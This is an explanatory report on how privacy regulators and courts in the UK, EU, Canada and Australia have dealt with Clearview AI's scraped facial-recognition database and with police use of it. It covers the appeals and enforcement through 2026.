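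By then, the British police trials were over. Daily Research News reported that the information commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, said Clearview no longer offered its services in the UK but "may be continuing to process significant volumes" of British people's information. Removing people's faces from the database required action against the company, because a ruling against a police force would have dealt only with past searches.

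The ICO was separately looking at how British police had used Clearview. The equivalent inquiry in Australia led to the decision on the federal police. The ICO does not appear to have published a ruling against any British force, although the logs showed far more searches by the National Crime Agency than by the Australian Federal Police.

### Europe's separate rules for police and companies

In the European Union, the GDPR bars companies like Clearview from using biometric data to identify people unless one of a few exceptions applies, such as explicit consent. It can apply to a company outside the EU that monitors the behaviour of people inside it.

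A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, covers police investigating crimes, and each member state must write it into its own legislation. Police do not need a suspect's consent, but they may use biometric data only when strictly necessary and with safeguards. They usually also need a basis in EU or national law. Clearview's failure to ask for consent was therefore central to the case against the company, while a case against police depended on whether their searches were necessary and authorised.

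The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, told members of the European Parliament in a June 2020 reply that it doubted any EU or national law gave police a basis for using a service like Clearview. It concluded that such use would probably break EU data protection rules, but its opinion did not bind any police force.

Sweden's regulator, IMY, reached a similar conclusion about searches the police had already run. In February 2021 it fined the national police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for processing biometric data unlawfully and failing to assess the risks beforehand. It also told the force to train its staff, to try to get Clearview to erase the data officers had sent it, and to inform the people affected where secrecy rules allowed.

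Finland's deputy data protection ombudsman reprimanded the police in September 2021 but did not fine them. The police leadership was legally responsible for the data, even though it had not approved the trial. The ombudsman ordered the police to notify the people they could identify and to ask Clearview to delete the pictures. Neither country could be sure that the data would be deleted, because police could only ask Clearview, an American company, to erase photos that officers had uploaded.

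The first European action against Clearview itself was much smaller. Matthias Marx, a member of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, complained to the Hamburg regulator after learning that the company had photos of him. In January 2021 the regulator found that Clearview had no legal basis for processing his biometric data, and moved to make it delete the list of numbers derived from his face. The regulator did not demand that the company delete the photos, and its action covered only Marx. The privacy group noyb, which supported him, criticised the action as too narrow.

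The French regulator, the CNIL, published an order on 16 December 2021 giving Clearview two months to stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis and to delete what it already had. The CNIL also found that Clearview had made it hard for people to see or erase their data, for example by limiting them to two requests a year. Clearview had no office in the EU, so no single regulator could take the lead for the whole bloc, and the order covered only people in France.

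### How much the reporting caused

The reporting had a clearer effect on the cases against police than on those against Clearview. Clearview admitted scraping photos, so regulators could investigate it without knowing exactly who its customers were. To investigate a police force, they first needed to know that its officers had used the software, which several forces had denied.

Finland is the clearest example of BuzzFeed's reporting bringing a case to a regulator. The police reported themselves to the ombudsman in April 2021, before BuzzFeed's August article appeared, because its questions had alerted their leaders to the trial of Clearview AI. Without those questions, the ombudsman would probably have had no case to decide.

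The four Canadian regulators announced their investigation of Clearview on 21 February 2020, six days before BuzzFeed News published its story on the leaked logs, so the logs could not have been the reason for it. They announced it "in the wake of numerous media reports", according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Commissioners Launch Joint Investigation into Clearview AI* (2020). The Toronto Star had reported on the Toronto police's use of Clearview on 13 February, as Citizen Lab's *Toronto police chief halts use of controversial facial recognition tool* (2020) noted.

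BuzzFeed's 5 February story about Clearview's foreign ambitions may have been one of the "numerous" reports. But the regulators cited the New York Times, the broadcaster CBC and the Toronto Star, among others, for the background to their investigation. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners used BuzzFeed's story on the logs as evidence that Clearview had publicly described Canada as part of its core market, which helped them show that Canadian law applied.

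The leak mattered more in the RCMP case. Charlie Angus, a member of parliament, had complained to the federal commissioner in late January 2020, before any of the BuzzFeed stories. On 29 January the RCMP told the commissioner's office that it had not used Clearview. The staff who answered had consulted the force's technical experts, none of whom knew about it. The RCMP corrected its answer only after news broke that someone had stolen Clearview's client list.

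The RCMP publicly admitted using Clearview AI on 27 February, the same day that BuzzFeed News and the Toronto Star published their stories. It had refused for nearly a month to say whether it used the software, according to Schwartz (2020) in *RCMP using controversial facial recognition tech from Clearview AI*. The privacy commissioner opened an investigation into the RCMP the next day and gave the admission as the reason, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *OPC launches investigation into RCMP's use of facial recognition technology* (2020). News of the theft had come out a day before the BuzzFeed story, so it is hard to tell how much the reporters added to the pressure. They did expose denials by other forces. Nine of the dozens of Canadian forces that had used Clearview had originally said they had not, according to Patriquin (2020) in *Dozens of Canadian police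 forces have used Clearview AI facial recognition*.

The evidence from Australia and Sweden is weaker. The OAIC started its inquiries a month before the logs became public, though Australian forces admitted their trials in the months after a news report on Clearview's wide use by police, according to iTnews' *Cop-used Clearview AI breached Australians' privacy, investigation finds*. IMY opened its Swedish inquiry after media reports that police might have used the software. BuzzFeed News had listed Sweden in February 2020, so its story may have contributed, but that does not prove it prompted the inquiry.

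Complaints from privacy groups may have strengthened the British and French cases, but they did not start them. Privacy International, noyb and two other groups filed complaints with regulators in the UK, France, Italy, Greece and Austria on 27 May 2021. By then the ICO had been investigating for ten months, and the CNIL had been receiving complaints from individuals since May 2020. After the ICO's announcement that November, Privacy International's *Victory! The ICO provisionally issues £17 million fine* (2021) presented the decision as following the group's submissions. The groups' complaints could have made more difference in Italy, Greece and Austria, where regulators had not yet ruled at the end of 2021.

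## Whether the rulings against Clearview have held, 2022 to 2026

Most of the rulings against Clearview have survived its appeals so far, but regulators have had little success making the company pay or delete anything. UK courts are still deciding whether a country can apply its privacy law to a foreign company that has no office or customers there.

### The British fine and the first appeal

In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview £7,552,800, less than half the £17 million it had proposed six months earlier. It also ordered the company to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it had already collected. The ICO found breaches of ten articles of the GDPR, including the rules on biometric data and on people's rights to see and erase their information.

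Clearview appealed in June 2022. It had no office in the UK, and its foreign clients by then were in countries such as Panama, Brazil, Mexico and the Dominican Republic. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO, first considered whether the regulator had any power over the company. On 17 October 2023, nearly a year after the hearing, it ruled that the ICO had none.

The UK GDPR applies to a foreign company only if its activity is of a kind that the law covers and the company has a sufficient link to the UK. One such link is handling data in a way "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people there. The First-tier Tribunal found that Clearview had this link because its clients used the service to monitor people. But it decided that the activity fell outside the law because those clients all used the service for foreign law enforcement or national security.

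The First-tier Tribunal gave very little reasoning for its conclusion on the exemption. It discussed at length Clearview's main argument, that the company lacked a link to the UK. On the exemption, it explained only what Clearview's clients did, not why a private company should be exempt too. The Upper Tribunal later called the conclusion a "non sequitur".

Three judges of the Upper Tribunal reversed the decision on 6 October 2025, ruling for the ICO on three of its four grounds. On the remaining ground, the ICO argued that the 721 British trial searches of 2019 and 2020 gave it a separate basis for acting. The judges refused to consider this because the ICO had not pursued the point at the earlier hearing. The ruling on the ICO's powers therefore rests almost entirely on the database and how Clearview's foreign clients use it, not on the British use that BuzzFeed News reported.

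### Whether collecting photos is monitoring

Clearview's barrister, Anya Proops, argued that gathering and filing data is not monitoring unless someone also examines it. Clearview's software sorts faces by how similar they look, regardless of what the people are doing, and she said that nobody at the company could see the data. She relied on *Soriano*, an earlier Court of Appeal case in which a judge said that merely building a collection of data about someone's behaviour "might not" be enough. Her argument is reasonable, because a very wide definition of monitoring could cover many ordinary photo collections.

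The ICO answered that a security camera in a hotel lobby, for example, monitors people from the moment it starts recording, even if nobody ever watches the footage. The judges agreed, because someone had made the recording so that it could be checked later.

The judges also had an example of what Clearview stored. The photos and links it had gathered about one man showed him smoking, drinking, performing music, holding a large number of dollar bills and carrying a handgun. Some photos showed him with the same child over time, suggesting he was a father, and others were police mugshots. Clearview had all this in its searchable system before any client uploaded his picture. The judges rejected the point about sorting by face because anyone who wants to monitor people would file the information by person.

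The hotel comparison is imperfect because a camera records everyone who passes through one place, while Clearview collects pictures that other people chose to take and post. The judges accepted that gathering data about behaviour would probably not count as monitoring on its own. Clearview went further by organising the data by face, and its only purpose was to let investigators look people up. That distinguishes it from a family photo site or a newspaper archive, but the judges' definition of monitoring is still broad. It covers automatic collection and sorting with a view to possible later profiling, even by somebody else.

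The judges gave a second reason that doesn't depend on this definition. Even if Clearview did no monitoring itself, its work was "related to" its clients' monitoring. Proops replied that the rule was aimed at whoever does the monitoring, and that a supplier cannot know what clients do with their results. She conceded that Clearview would be in "grave difficulty" on an ordinary reading of the words, but asked the judges to read them narrowly because the law was reaching into other countries. They refused because the legislators had plainly meant the law to apply abroad. Clearview also had a general idea of what its clients were doing, because its marketing presented the service as a way to learn about people as well as identify them.

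She also objected that police in Latin America would rarely find British people in their results. The judges answered that every search compares the uploaded face with the whole database, which inevitably includes people in the UK. They left it to a later hearing to decide whether a large fine was proportionate to so few British results.

*Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a Clearview prototype that could follow a face search with automated research into the person's online identity, background and associates. If Clearview sells it, the claim that the company only helps to identify people will be harder to defend, although the British case concerns the older service.

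### Whether a supplier shares a government's exemption

Everyone in the British case agreed that the GDPR does not apply to foreign governments, but they disputed whether it applies to a company that works for them. Clearview argued that a police officer's upload and the company's answer were "two sides of the same coin". It said that if the UK regulated the answer, it would change a tool that foreign police rely on and so indirectly control those police forces. This is partly true, because deleting British faces would change what police in Brazil, for example, could find.

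The ICO replied that its orders were addressed to a private company and concerned the company's own conduct. Clearview scrapes and sorts photos long before a client asks for anything. The ICO also argued that Clearview's approach would leave a gap if British police became customers, because a separate law would govern their searches but no data protection law would govern Clearview's part in them.

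Privacy International, which intervened in the case, argued that the exemption did not concern foreign governments. The exemption's wording comes from the EU's version of the GDPR, which excludes activities "outside the scope of Union law". The charity read this as referring to powers that EU countries kept for themselves, such as national security. International law protects foreign states instead. A private company can sometimes share that protection, for example when it acts as a state's agent, but Clearview said it was not acting as one.

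The judges preferred Privacy International's reading and said that the ICO's would have led to the same result. Clearview's position was also awkward because it stressed, when arguing about monitoring, that it was independent of its clients and did not know what they did with the results, but said, when arguing for the exemption, that its work and theirs had merged.

The ruling seems right on this point, because if affecting a foreign police force were enough for an exemption, almost any company that sold the force software could claim one. But the judges acknowledged that no earlier case had settled what the words meant, and the question remained open enough for an appeal.

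### The Court of Appeal

The Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal in December 2025, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. News outlets had not reported a judgment by early December 2026.

The appeal raises three questions: whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its work is related to its clients' monitoring, and whether working for foreign states exempts it. Rijo (2026) explained these in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, drawing on Privacy International's written argument. Privacy International told the court that the appeal must fail if Clearview itself monitors people, because the argument about foreign states would then not help the company.

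Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview denies monitoring behaviour and says an order to delete data could end its business. The £7.5 million fine is therefore probably the smaller threat. If the company cannot tell which faces are British, it might have to delete far more than those to be sure of complying.

If Clearview wins, the fine and the deletion order will probably be overturned. If it loses, and any further appeal fails, a new panel of the First-tier Tribunal will consider whether the company broke the law and whether the fine was fair. No British court or tribunal has decided either question, more than four years after the ICO imposed the fine.

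### Canada

Clearview also challenged in court the orders that the regulators in British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec issued in December 2021. It lost in British Columbia in December 2024, and again on appeal in February 2026.

Clearview mainly argued that a province could not keep regulating a company that had left. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia rejected this argument in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026). It held that a regulator can still act on what a company did in the province before leaving. Clearview had also continued to collect images of the faces of people in British Columbia, which was enough of a connection to the province even without customers there. The court upheld the regulator's findings that social media photos were not "publicly available" in the legal sense and that Clearview lacked a reasonable purpose for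 using them.

The order requires Clearview to make "best efforts" to stop collecting images of British Columbians' faces and to delete those it has. Clearview said it could not do this, although it had agreed to similar steps for residents of Illinois after a lawsuit there. It did not tell the regulator why it could not do the same for British Columbia.

Evidence from the British case suggests that Clearview would have difficulty excluding the residents of a particular place. For Illinois, it blocked photos with location data from the state and stopped making face data from web pages with words such as "Chicago" in their addresses. But only about 2% of the images in its database carried location data, by a January 2022 estimate, so similar measures for British Columbia could still miss most of the people who live there. The requirement of "best efforts" allows for that difficulty but makes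 it harder to tell when Clearview has complied.

On 20 April 2026, Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal. The court's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) showed no decision by 4 June.

Clearview did better in Alberta. In May 2025 a judge agreed that the province's privacy law applied to the company and accepted that Clearview's purpose was not reasonable. But he found that the law's narrow definition of "publicly available" information violated freedom of expression, partly because it could restrict ordinary search engines. That partly supports the comparison with Google that Clearview made to the Canadian regulators in 2020, but it did not make Clearview's use of the photos lawful. In Quebec, a court granted part of the company's request for confidentiality in March 2025 but had not yet ruled on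 the order itself, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface*.

### Australia

Clearview asked a tribunal to review the Australian decision too. In May 2023 the tribunal found that the company was doing business in Australia and had collected sensitive information there without consent. Clearview withdrew its challenge that August, and the 2021 order remained in force.

A year later Carly Kind, the new privacy commissioner, announced that the regulator would take no further action against Clearview for the time being. She said she had considered whether to spend more of the regulator's resources on a company that several others had already investigated. The decision was understandable for a small regulator, but it left Clearview under an order that nobody was trying to enforce.

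### The European fines

Clearview faces much larger fines in the EU. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it obeyed the earlier order. Austria's regulator found in 2023 that Clearview had broken the law but did not fine it. The Dutch regulator imposed the largest fine, €30.5 million, in September 2024, and threatened up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued.

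These penalties add up to about €96 million, not counting the further penalties the Dutch regulator threatened. Clearview appears to have paid none of it, and no country's regulator has announced that the company has deleted data on residents there. After the Dutch fine, Clearview's chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, said the company had no office or customers in the EU and called the decision "unenforceable".

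He may be right in practice. A European regulator can seize money or property only where it has authority, and Clearview has no known assets in the EU. To collect the fines in the United States, a regulator would have to persuade an American court to enforce a foreign penalty, which American courts generally refuse to do. The Dutch regulator said it was investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible, and in October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria. A criminal case could make it risky for the managers to travel to Europe, but it would not by itself get any photos deleted.

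Supporters of the GDPR hoped it would protect people in Europe from companies abroad. *60 miliard tváří*, Vlačihová's article on the Czech technology site Lupa, described the Clearview case as a test of European enforcement that had not gone well so far. The fines may still have helped keep Clearview from selling to European police, since any force that bought the service would now know regulators considered it illegal. But Clearview had said it had no EU contracts before any of these fines, so it is hard to know how much the fines changed.

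### Clearview's position in 2026

Clearview's database has grown throughout these cases, from more than 3 billion images in early 2020 to over 20 billion in October 2022 and about 30 billion in 2023. The headline of Vlačihová's article gives 60 billion in 2026, which is plausible but uncertain. In 2022 the company estimated that it was adding 75 million images a day. At that rate the database would have passed 100 billion by mid-2026, so either growth has slowed or one of the numbers is wrong.

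Clearview ruled out serving adversaries of the United States in 2020, and has said at various times that it also does not serve customers in Canada, Australia, the UK or the EU. Cushing and Masnick report in *Clearview stories* that the US immigration agency ICE pays for the service. Kimery (2026) reports in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the US Bureau of Indian Affairs was seeking six accounts for missing-person cases in September 2026, months after it had started using the software.

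### Operation Renewed Hope

An American agency with a Clearview account can also search for people in countries that Clearview has left. In July and August 2023, Homeland Security Investigations, the ICE division that investigates cross-border crime, led Operation Renewed Hope, a three-week effort to identify children in images from old, unsolved abuse cases. Agencies from Canada, the UK and Australia took part, and the investigators used Clearview. The American agency reported 311 probable identifications, but the investigators also used other tools, so the total doesn't measure how many children they would have missed without Clearview.

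Homeland Security Investigations led the work and had access to Clearview, so its own staff probably ran the searches. It is not publicly known whether any Canadian, British or Australian officer ran one, or whether those agencies supplied photos for the Americans to search. The difference matters legally because an officer who receives a name from an American colleague has not used Clearview directly and may not know that the name came from it.

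The rulings against police forces do not clearly cover this arrangement. The Canadian privacy commissioner's reasoning in the RCMP case could apply, because he objected to police collecting information that someone else had gathered unlawfully, but that case concerned searches from the force's own accounts. The Australian ruling would be relevant if the federal police sent photos to the Americans for a Clearview search, since it faulted the force for sharing images of victims and suspects without first assessing the risks. It is less relevant to a force that only receives a lead. The UK appears to have no comparable ruling.

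Police in a country can therefore still benefit from Clearview's searches after the company withdraws. Deleting that country's faces from the database would have a greater effect, because American investigators could no longer find them either. It would also remove some photos that might identify an abused child from that country.
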